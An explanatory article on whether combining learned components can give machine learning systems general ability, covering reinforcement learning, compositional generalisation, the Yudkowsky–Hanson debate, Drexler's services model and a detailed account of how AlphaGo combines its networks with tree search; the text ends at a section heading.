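# Can Combining Learned Components Give Machine Learning Systems General Cognitive Ability?

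## What it means to combine learned parts, and what could carry over

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from examples or from trial and error, instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Many machine learning systems contain several learned parts. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a part that proposed moves with a part that judged positions. A chatbot working on a hard question may pass its draft to a second model for checking. A single model can also have many skills, such as reading a table and adding numbers, and a new task may need both. Researchers disagree about whether combining such parts in new ways produces ability outside the areas in which the parts learned, and whether enough of that would amount to general cognitive ability.

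### How the parts learn

Nearly all of these parts are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. It takes in numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or the positions of stones on a board. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results on, and the final numbers represent an answer. The multipliers are called weights, and they hold everything the network has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces and objects. So even a single network already does a modest kind of recombination.

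In supervised training, the network receives inputs whose correct answers are already known. An algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. A language model is a network trained in much this way on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

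Reinforcement learning (RL) does without worked answers. The system makes an attempt, the attempt earns a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually bare version. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether the final result was right and whether the answer followed a set layout, and nobody showed the model how to reason. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

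$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Leaving the layout aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25, each right answer gets about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this training raised the model's average score on a single attempt from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such training can stall if all 16 answers are wrong, because they all earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to strengthen.

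DeepSeek's model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, as most strong language models now do. Each written step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so it can work from intermediate results instead of reaching the answer in a single step.

Developers can also use text of this kind to train other models. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, its finished reasoning model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that these students did better than small models the company had tried to train directly by RL. Distillation makes it harder to tell where a skill came from, since the student never went through the training that produced the skill in the teacher.

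In self-play, a system plays against copies of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from random weights and the rules of the game. Each game was scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training moved the network's forecasts closer to the actual results, and its suggested moves closer to those that a search through possible continuations had favoured. Because the player and its opponent share one network, the opponent improves as the player does, and no human has to supply harder games.

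One measure of success also needs explaining. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. To get a steadier estimate, they drew more attempts than they needed, $n$ in all, counted the $c$ correct ones, and worked out the chance that a random pick of $k$ would include at least one of those:

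$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They averaged this over all the problems. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, the value for one problem is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@100, the model has probably become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. A rise in pass@100 is better evidence that the model can solve problems it couldn't before, though lucky guesses also raise the score when k is large, especially if the answer is a small whole number.

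### Components, and what chains of them can do

A component is a learned part that does one identifiable job. It may be a separate network, a skill inside a network, or a single call to a model. Composition means using the output of one component as the input of another. If f does the first job and g the second, the composition is g(f(x)). For example, sorting the letters "cab" gives "abc", and shifting each letter of the result one place forward in the alphabet gives "bcd".

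Both functions come from Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, who trained small networks on six of them:

| Function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| sort | puts letters in alphabetical order | banana → aaabnn |
| shift | moves each letter one place forward (z becomes a) | banana → cbobob |
| filter | keeps only the vowels | banana → aaa |
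| mode | returns the most frequent letter | banana → a |
| union | keeps each letter once, in order of first appearance | banana → ban |
| concatenate | appends a second string to the first | ban, ana → banana |

Recombination is appealing mostly because a few parts can form many combinations. If functions can be repeated, six of them give 36 ordered pairs, 216 ordered triples and 46,656 chains of six. A learner that had mastered the six functions and how to chain them in general could handle all of these with little more learning than the six functions require. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that because the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the length of the chain, no system can learn each one from scratch, and a general system would have to learn basic skills and then how to compose them.

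This count somewhat overstates the variety, because different chains often do the same thing. Sorting twice gives the same result as sorting once, and "cab" becomes "bcd" whether it is sorted or shifted first. (The order can matter when the string contains a z, since "az" becomes "ba" if sorted first and "ab" if shifted first.) For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should count as new only if it turns inputs into outputs in a way that no combination in the training data did. That seems right, because otherwise a network could pass a test of "unseen" combinations by repeating a function it had already learned from a different chain.

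Some tasks are also impossible for any chain of these six functions, however long. All six return letters, so no chain can report that "cab" has three letters. No chain can reverse a word either, even though the answer consists of letters. Any chain that includes sort gives the same output for "tap" and "pat", whose reversals differ, and a chain without sort leaves the letters it keeps in their original order.

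How much this limit matters depends on the parts. Engineers can build any logical function, including all of a computer's arithmetic, by wiring together enough copies of a single logic gate, NAND. So a small set of parts can be enough to build everything, but it can also lack something that no rearrangement will supply. Anyone can work out which is true of six string functions, but nobody has a full list of the parts in a large network, and much of the disagreement about recombination is based on guesses about what those parts are.

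### What may survive a move to a new domain

When a system has learned one game or subject and its makers turn to another, three different things may carry over. Showing that one of them carries over is not evidence that the others do.

Method transfer means that the same training procedure works in a new domain when training starts from scratch there. AlphaZero is the standard example. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind applied one algorithm, with the same network design and almost the same settings, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and it beat a leading program in each. But they trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so the chess network used nothing that the Go network had learned.

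Weight transfer takes the numbers a network learned in one domain and uses them in another, with or without further training. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, took a network that had learned Minishogi, a smaller version of shogi, and had it play full shogi with no extra training. It won 97% of its games against a network trained on full shogi. The comparison slightly favored the Minishogi network, because every network trained for 20 hours and games on small boards run faster, so it had probably played more games in training. In most other pairings of distinct games, the transferred network won almost no games.

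Skill transfer, the most ambitious of the three, means that a system trained on one kind of task gets better at a different kind without training on it. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against itself. Its average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, though this training included no benchmark problems. The games almost certainly didn't teach the model algebra, which must have been in its pretraining data. They may have made it better at applying what it had already learned, which would still be skill transfer.

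Weight transfer and skill transfer overlap somewhat, since a language model that moves from poker to algebra also keeps its weights. They differ in how far apart the tasks are. Minishogi and shogi share pieces, moves and aims, while poker and algebra share at most ways of thinking.

### How far beyond the training examples

A second distinction is between kinds of new problems. Researchers call a problem out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in a way they can specify. The term covers everything from a slightly longer sum to a subject absent from the training data. *OMEGA*, a benchmark of mathematics problems by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), separates three steps.

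The first, which they call exploratory generalisation, is solving harder problems of the same kind. For example, a model practises counting the rectangles that fit inside an octagon, then has to do the same for a twelve-sided figure, which requires the same method but more steps.

Compositional generalisation means solving combinations of known components that did not occur in training. In one example, a model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$. The first factors into $(x^3 - 1)(x^2 + 1)$ and the second into $(x^2 - 4)(x^2 + 1)$, so the answer is $x^2 + 1$. Someone who can factor polynomials and knows what a common divisor is already has the knowledge needed to solve this problem.

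Transformative generalisation, the hardest kind, requires a new operation or strategy, beyond any recombination of known ones. In training, for example, the model goes through cases one at a time to count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. In the test, it must find the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing the cases takes longer as n grows. It is quicker to count all $3^n$ words that unlimited letters would allow and then subtract the three that use a single letter n times, which leaves $3^n - 3$.

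It is debatable whether that last trick is new. Any model pretrained on a lot of mathematics has encountered "count too many, then subtract", so it may only need to recall the right tool. The line between the second and third steps depends on which parts we assume the learner already has, just as reversing a word becomes possible once someone adds "reverse" to the six functions. Researchers can draw that line sharply in a small experiment, where they control all the training data, but with a large language model they can usually establish only that a particular round of training did not include the trick.

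### What general ability would have to mean

"General cognitive ability" is a useful goal only if some result could show that a system lacks it. It becomes testable if a system must be competent at unrelated tasks and learn unfamiliar ones quickly.

How general a system is depends on which tasks we treat as unrelated. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale of generality that puts mastery of board games at level 2, because it is skill in one family of tasks, while level 5 requires the whole range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaZero's three games would count as one domain on this scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, working memory and hearing, and gives each a tenth of the total score, so a system that was perfect at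 mathematics but scored zero in every other area would get 10%.

Breadth alone isn't enough to show general ability. A company could put a chess network, a translation network and a tax network in one system, which would do well on any test covering those three subjects but fail at the first job nobody had foreseen. The second requirement is therefore the ability to learn new tasks quickly, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats as the core of intelligence. A test of this ability has to use tasks the system has not practised and limit how many examples it gets before it is scored. Quick learning in one domain isn't enough either, since a program that picked up any new board game in an hour might still be unable to read a letter.

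Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) turn these requirements into a procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They list ten faculties, including learning, and propose testing a system on each with several tasks kept private until the test. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperformed.

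They also recommend testing the whole system, including its harness, the software around a model that controls what input each model call gets and what happens to its output. This is sensible for systems built from several parts, because people use the combination. But it makes it hard to tell which parts are responsible for a success. If a programmer writes a "reverse" function into the harness, the system can reverse words even though none of its learned parts learned to. To find out what joining the learned parts contributes, an experimenter also has to test them separately and check how much of the solution a person wrote into the harness.

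## The dispute over whether general ability comes from many parts or one method

The best-known argument about what general ability is made of began in 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argued mostly about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "foom", and Hanson thought this unlikely. But they also disagreed about what makes any system broadly capable, a question that matters however fast AI improves.

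Yudkowsky thought general ability depends mostly on architecture, meaning the basic design of a mind or program, including how it learns. Hanson thought it depends mostly on content, meaning accumulated knowledge and specialised know-how. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review that compares the debate's predictions with later events, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the programs of the time from human-level AI. Hanson thought that most tools also need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users.

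Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly over Cyc, a project whose staff encode common-sense facts by hand in logical notation. Hanson found it promising because a program that knew enough might then read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English name in the database with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. He expected it to keep a little arithmetic and logic but nothing about the real world. Cyc now has about 25 million axioms, and language models are far more capable. Hanson was wrong about Cyc, but that is evidence only against content that people enter by hand.

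### The argument from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. It had one network where AlphaGo had two, and it became superhuman after three days of self-play. (It still searched through possible continuations before moving, so the design had fewer parts, not just one.) Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence against Hanson. The core of the argument is short:

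1. If strong ability rests mainly on accumulated knowledge and special-purpose parts, a system that discards them should get weaker.
2. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero used none of it.
3. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than every earlier version.
4. So the design and the learning method matter more, and accumulated content less, than Hanson supposed.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero, largely from existing ideas and Google's own chips. As he understood Hanson's view, adapting AI to any one field should instead take components from many different companies.

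Yudkowsky grants in the post that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", that it lacks whatever makes people far more general, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise by playing itself. But he argues that if progress is supposed to be slow and confined to one field at a time even for systems that have what AlphaGo lacks, then a system without it shouldn't have been able to do what AlphaGo Zero did. He adds that Hanson could still reply that the world may contain a great many facts that are hard to learn however fast a system thinks.

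That defence is better than Yudkowsky allowed. A Go program can produce its own evidence because the rules determine who won, and it can play millions of games for little more than the cost of computing. But a program can't learn which of two drugs damages the liver by playing against itself. It needs results from a trial. Starting from nothing did not work for every game either. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that DeepMind's player for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, needed to start from human play. So the fourth step follows for fields that a computer can simulate exactly and score, but there is less evidence for it elsewhere.

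AlphaGo Zero provides even less evidence of breadth. Its successor, AlphaZero, added chess and shogi only by applying the same method to each game, which produced three separate specialists rather than one system that could play all three.

The result was still some evidence, though. People who discussed the post at the time pointed out that similar networks had already taken over image recognition and Atari games, so AlphaGo Zero was perhaps the third or fourth case of a simple learned system replacing a complicated hand-built one. Each additional case makes it a bit less likely that every field needs its own specialized methods.

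### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that computer science has had tools like this for decades. Sorting algorithms are simple and superhuman. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, predicts better than people do in many subjects and needs little more than a standard operation on tables of numbers. Such tools work on tasks across many fields, but they had not brought anyone close to human-level AI. To make software do something broad, programmers combine simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes most of the work. If general ability is like other software in this respect, AlphaGo Zero merely added one more simple general tool. Hanson saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or even close to the last.

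He also argued that uneventful days count as evidence. A big terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each quiet day is slight evidence that they are not, and big attacks will still happen now and then even if the rate is constant. Similarly, the appearance of a powerful new tool is evidence that a few tools will be enough, but all the days without one are evidence for the opposite view, and the two might balance out overall.

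This is a fair warning against getting excited by single results, but it applies less well if the new tool is different in kind from the old ones. Programmers use sorting and regression as parts of larger programs, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced a larger program, in a field where programmers had long relied on accumulating specialized knowledge of the game.

The comparison with ordinary software also overlooks how a learned system might combine its parts. People combine simple tools by hand because each tool does only what somebody wrote it to do. A learned system might work out the combinations during training, so it would still be complex, but no programmer would have to manage the complexity. Hanson said that the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, and in 2017 the human brain was the only candidate. One reader objected that a single evolved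 example sets an upper limit on how complex such a system must be but is little evidence of the minimum, which seems right.

### The toolbox argument

Talk of "many parts" can suggest a separate module for every subject. A participant in the discussion of Hanson's reply objected that evolution never selected people for chemistry or theoretical physics. Those abilities came from capacities that evolved for other purposes, so it would be odd if AI had to acquire them one by one.

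Another participant replied by comparing the parts to tools in a toolbox. A toolbox has no special tool for building wardrobes or chests of drawers. Each tool does one narrow subtask, and building a piece of furniture takes several tools. Likewise, the parts can be highly specialised while the set is general, as long as the set covers enough subtasks. This answers the objection about chemistry, since a system doesn't need a chemistry part if it can do chemistry with parts that have other uses too.

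The toolbox argument is about composition and has the same appeal as chaining the six string functions. Whether a network can learn to make such combinations internally is an old question, which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised as a challenge to neural networks in 1988. But even if the parts do combine, the argument works only if the toolbox covers every subtask that matters and something picks the tools and puts them in order.

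A collection of narrow programs needs something to decide how to use them. Similarly, much of a carpenter's skill lies in deciding what will fit, ordering the cuts, and noticing when a joint is out of line, which the tools can't do. One reader proposed a program for this role, similar to IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, that would look at a task and decide which of several narrow programs to apply. This works when one of the programs suits the task as it stands. Dividing an unfamiliar job into steps that suit the available programs is much harder, and a program that could do it for any job would already have much of the generality that the collection was meant to explain.

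The component that chooses among the others doesn't need every skill itself. It does need to select the right component for a task and judge the result, just as the head of a building firm may be a poor bricklayer but needs to know what bricklayers can do and whether a wall is straight.

A fixed set of parts may also lack one that a task needs, as the six string functions lacked "reverse". A carpenter without a chisel can buy one, make one, or redesign the joint to avoid chiselling. A system with fixed parts can only try to do the task with the parts it has, which is sometimes impossible. The toolbox comparison leaves out the ability to acquire a missing part quickly, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

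### Services that build other services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an answer to both problems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating text, recognising images or planning a car's route. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. Drexler calls the complete version comprehensive AI services (CAIS) and argues that it would amount to general intelligence, although no single service would need to be general.

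The argument starts from the premise that AI will gradually take over human tasks of every kind. AI research and development consists of such tasks, including interpreting what a client wants, suggesting a design, testing it and upgrading it after complaints. So AI will gradually take over making AI services too, and a collection of services that can make any service it lacks has no permanent gaps.

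Drexler suggests choosing among services by using a network to represent each task and each service as a long list of numbers. The numbers fix its position in a space where similar jobs lie close together. The system sends a new request to the nearest services or, if none fits, to the services that develop services. In principle, this lets the system handle tasks that no existing service can do. In 2019, automated development was more limited. Programs could search for better network designs, but people had to define the range of designs to search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

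If the builder can produce a competent service for any task, then it is already general by any test of behaviour, and the collection of services gets its generality from the builder. Drexler more or less accepts this, since he equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop capabilities. But he rejects the further idea that learning a task and performing it must happen inside one agent.

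On this view, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. AlphaZero's training procedure is a service that builds services, though only for board games. It takes the rules of a game and produces a player specialized in that game. A few powerful methods of the kind Yudkowsky describes could similarly produce the many parts Hanson describes. The two camps could still disagree about whether those parts would work better as separate systems or as one.

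Drexler's critics had a good argument on that question. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who held that training one system from input to final output works better than dividing the job into designed stages. Computer vision and language processing had already moved to that approach. Shah expected structured collections of services to come first, because they need less computing, but he expected a unified agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody could build it. A second critic added that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly, that services needing similar faculties would be more efficient as one, and that combining modules for a new task would require a broad understanding of the world.

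Hanson thought the critics were reading too much into how little structure they could see, since the best systems of 2019 already had a lot of it and systems of much larger scope would need a lot more. He compared the question to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Making it in-house tends to be better when it needs tight coordination with the firm's central decisions, or when a workable contract with a supplier is hard to write.

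That comparison also gives a usable rule for AI components, which is to separate a task when the rest of the system needs only its result. Understanding a sentence and choosing words for its translation depend on each other at every step, so they are hard to separate well. Protein structure prediction is easier to separate because the predictor takes a sequence and returns a shape, which the rest of the system can use without any information about how it was computed.

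### A general model with tools

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) proposes that three things together will be critical for AGI: the "world models" of Gemini, the company's general model; AlphaGo's search and planning techniques; and specialised tools. A world model here is learned knowledge of how the world looks and behaves, which Gemini draws from text, images, audio, video and code. If Gemini needed the structure of a protein, for example, it could call AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure predictor.

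The reasoning is that a general system has to understand the physical world and plan, but doesn't have to contain every expert skill. In this proposal, the general model decides which tools it needs and when, so most of the system's breadth comes from that one component. AlphaFold, for example, makes the system better at biology but doesn't help it decide which questions are worth asking.

The proposal is less complete about which parts are missing. Hassabis says that DeepMind's scientific models are impressive but highly specialised, and that general systems will be needed to find connections between subjects. He also thinks that true invention needs something more than AlphaGo had, because a truly creative system would invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just find a new strategy in it. Inventing such a game would be a case of transformative generalisation, and the essay doesn't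 say which of the three ingredients would supply that ability, or whether a fourth is needed.

The essay's evidence from mathematics fits Shah's forecast fairly well. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, which combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search. A year later a more general model, an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode, reached gold-medal standard. But Hassabis says the later system also used an approach inspired by AlphaGo, so it kept the idea of search without using separate specialised systems.

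### What each position predicts, and what language models did to the dispute

These writers' arguments imply different things about what a broadly capable system should look like, and certain developments would weaken each argument. Most of the writers, however, did not state their views as forecasts that a single experiment could check.

| Position | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
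|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a few powerful methods | A simple design acquires many skills that nobody built in | Each new field keeps needing its own hand-built machinery |
| Hanson: many tools and much content | Broad systems are complicated and depend on large stores of accumulated knowledge | Systems keep getting broader while their designs stay simple |
| Drexler: a collection of services | Coordinated specialists, and services that make new ones, cover any task | One unified system beats the collection at most tasks |
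| Hassabis: a general model with search and tools | The combination does things that the model alone cannot | The model does as well without the other ingredients |

Large language models are the best test so far, because their abilities are broad and people know how they are built. One design, trained mainly to predict text, can translate, summarise, hold a conversation and write programs. During the earlier debate, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, but few people would put it so strongly now.

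After OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote a small working app from a short description, which nobody had specifically trained it to do, Yudkowsky called this a substantial victory for his model over Hanson's. He later said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued it should. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no cortex for designing cars. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports finding no such argument in the published debate. Yudkowsky did claim there that a system able to replace a person in biology research would also have to be able to learn many other jobs. That claim predicts broad ability but not a simple design. Even so, his general outlook did well here.

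Drexler conceded more in his 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He says that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models show how a single technology can provide many of them. He wrote that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his report's argument that a unified general agent would be more complicated than a collection of services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique from the same year, more bluntly faults the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses. It says the report therefore left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

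Drexler's remaining defence is that people still specialise these models, through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and instructions, and then link them with other models and programs. This is true, but general ability was originally supposed to come from combining specialists, whereas in practice developers start with a general model and make specialists from it.

The evidence on content favours Hanson. AlphaGo Zero did not use what people knew about Go, but language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, credited 18 people with work on the data, more than it credited for the architecture. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, so that an improvement in one project would help others, while Yudkowsky expected such sharing to be difficult. Most leading systems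 now use the same design, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text.

Each side was partly right, because "many parts or one method" doesn't distinguish the program that people write from what training puts into the weights. A language model's design is simple enough to describe in a few pages. Its weights contain an enormous amount of learned material, which may well include many specialised skills, as Hanson's view would suggest. In that case, the skills would come from training instead of being chosen by an engineer, and the network itself would have to select which ones to use and in what order.

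## How AlphaGo combines its networks with search, and where the method was reused

AlphaGo's components are easier to identify and study than a language model's because engineers chose them, wrote the program that joins them, and measured how well AlphaGo played without some of them. DeepMind later reused much of the design in other games and in mathematics, so AlphaGo and its successors also provide much of the evidence on method transfer.

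### The parts of the 2016 system

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can examine every continuation, so a program has to ignore most of them. It can do this by considering only a few promising moves in each position, and by stopping the search early and estimating who is winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a learned component for each of these tasks.

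The policy network proposes moves by giving each legal move in a board position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. On positions outside its training data, the network ranked the human's move first 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for winning games against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

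The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win. When it was trained on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result. Its average error was 0.19 on training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The developers therefore used another component, the improved policy network, to produce new training data. They collected 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and the policy network played both sides from each position to the end. After training on these, the value network's error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

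Fast playouts give a separate estimate of who is winning. A much simpler policy plays both sides from a position to the end of the game, and the program records the winner. This policy matched the human's move only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds.

### How tree search joins them

The program that joins these components is called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, in which each branch is a move. For every move $a$, it stores the policy network's probability $P(a)$, the number of times the search has tried the move, $N(a)$, and the average value of the positions that followed, $Q(a)$. It then repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

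1. Start from the current position and keep following the branch with the highest score, until the path reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Add the new position to the tree, and use the policy network to give its legal moves their probabilities.
3. Estimate who is winning there, by averaging the value network's output and the result of one playout.
4. Add this estimate to the average of every branch along the path, and raise each branch's visit count by one.

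When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average value would be riskier, since a move tried only twice can have a high average by luck.

The score in the first step comes from this selection rule:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all the moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose that $c = 1$ and that values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 10 visits. Move B has an average of 0.48, a probability of 0.3 and 2 visits. The total is 12 visits, and its square root is about 3.46:

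$$\text{A: } 0.50 + 0.6 \times \frac{3.46}{11} \approx 0.69 \qquad \text{B: } 0.48 + 0.3 \times \frac{3.46}{3} \approx 0.83$$

The search therefore explores B, even though A has the better average and the policy network gives A a higher probability. B has had only two visits, so its average is still unreliable. If B's average stays at 0.48, B gets the next three visits and then the search returns to A. If the next visit instead leads to a position worth 0.90, B's average rises to 0.62, and the search will visit B more. The policy network has the most influence early on, when there are few results, and the evaluations gradually come to matter most.

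In the notation g(f(x)), the policy network is f and the value network is g. The policy network proposes a move, the rules of Go determine the resulting position, and the value network estimates how good that position is. The search repeats this many times and averages the estimates, so a single bad one has little effect.

### What the parts achieve alone and together

Silver and colleagues played versions of AlphaGo with different components against each other and against other programs. They rated all the programs on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of games.

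| Components | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1,517 |
| Playouts only | 1,457 |

Every version except the one that used only the policy network used tree search, and the versions without a policy network got their move probabilities from a simpler learned rule. Crazy Stone, the strongest other program in the test, was rated 1,929. None of the three components reached that rating without the other two, but every pair did. The complete system won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, and a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0.

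The value network and the playouts probably work well together because they make different mistakes. The value network only approximates how a game between strong players would end, while a playout gives the exact result of a game between weak players.

A component that was better on its own could also make the whole system worse, so testing components separately could lead developers to pick the wrong ones. The policy network improved through reinforcement learning easily beat the original, yet AlphaGo played better with the original in its search. The developers' explanation is that humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare. In another test, a larger policy network whose answers were averaged over eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against AlphaGo's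 usual policy network when both played without search. Inside the search it won only 5%, because each answer took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, so the program could look at far fewer positions.

### Training the network on the search's own results

AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, has a simpler design. It drops the human games and the playouts, and merges the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs. The bigger change is that search also supplies the network's training targets, whereas in the 2016 system it only combined components after they had been trained.

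The method relies on the fact that a search usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program then runs 1,600 simulations, and the moves get 400, 1,120 and 80 visits, or 25%, 70% and 5% of the total. Training adjusts the network so that next time its first suggestions are closer to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. It also moves the network's forecast closer to the result of the game. Both adjustments come from reducing one quantity:

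$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), $v$ is the forecast of that result, $\pi_a$ is the share of search visits given to move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for that move. The last term discourages large weights, and its $c$ is unrelated to the $c$ in the selection rule. In the example, the middle term is about 1.09 before training and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which provides better targets.

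After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The developers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing its most probable move without search, was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the complete 2016 system that beat Fan Hui with all its networks, playouts and machines. The 2016 policy network was rated only 1,517 without search, on a scale that appears to be nearly the same. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned much of what earlier systems had to compute during a game.

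Search still added 2,130 Elo points. Taken at face value, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Elo ratings aren't that precise over such large gaps, but the network clearly had not learned everything that search could find.

Some of the improvement came from the design of the network. In a separate comparison, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at judging positions. Merging also saved computation, but the developers thought the more important effect was that one set of internal features had to serve both purposes. This supports Shah's view that training parts together can work better than dividing a task into separate stages, at least when the parts are this closely related.

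### From Go to chess and shogi

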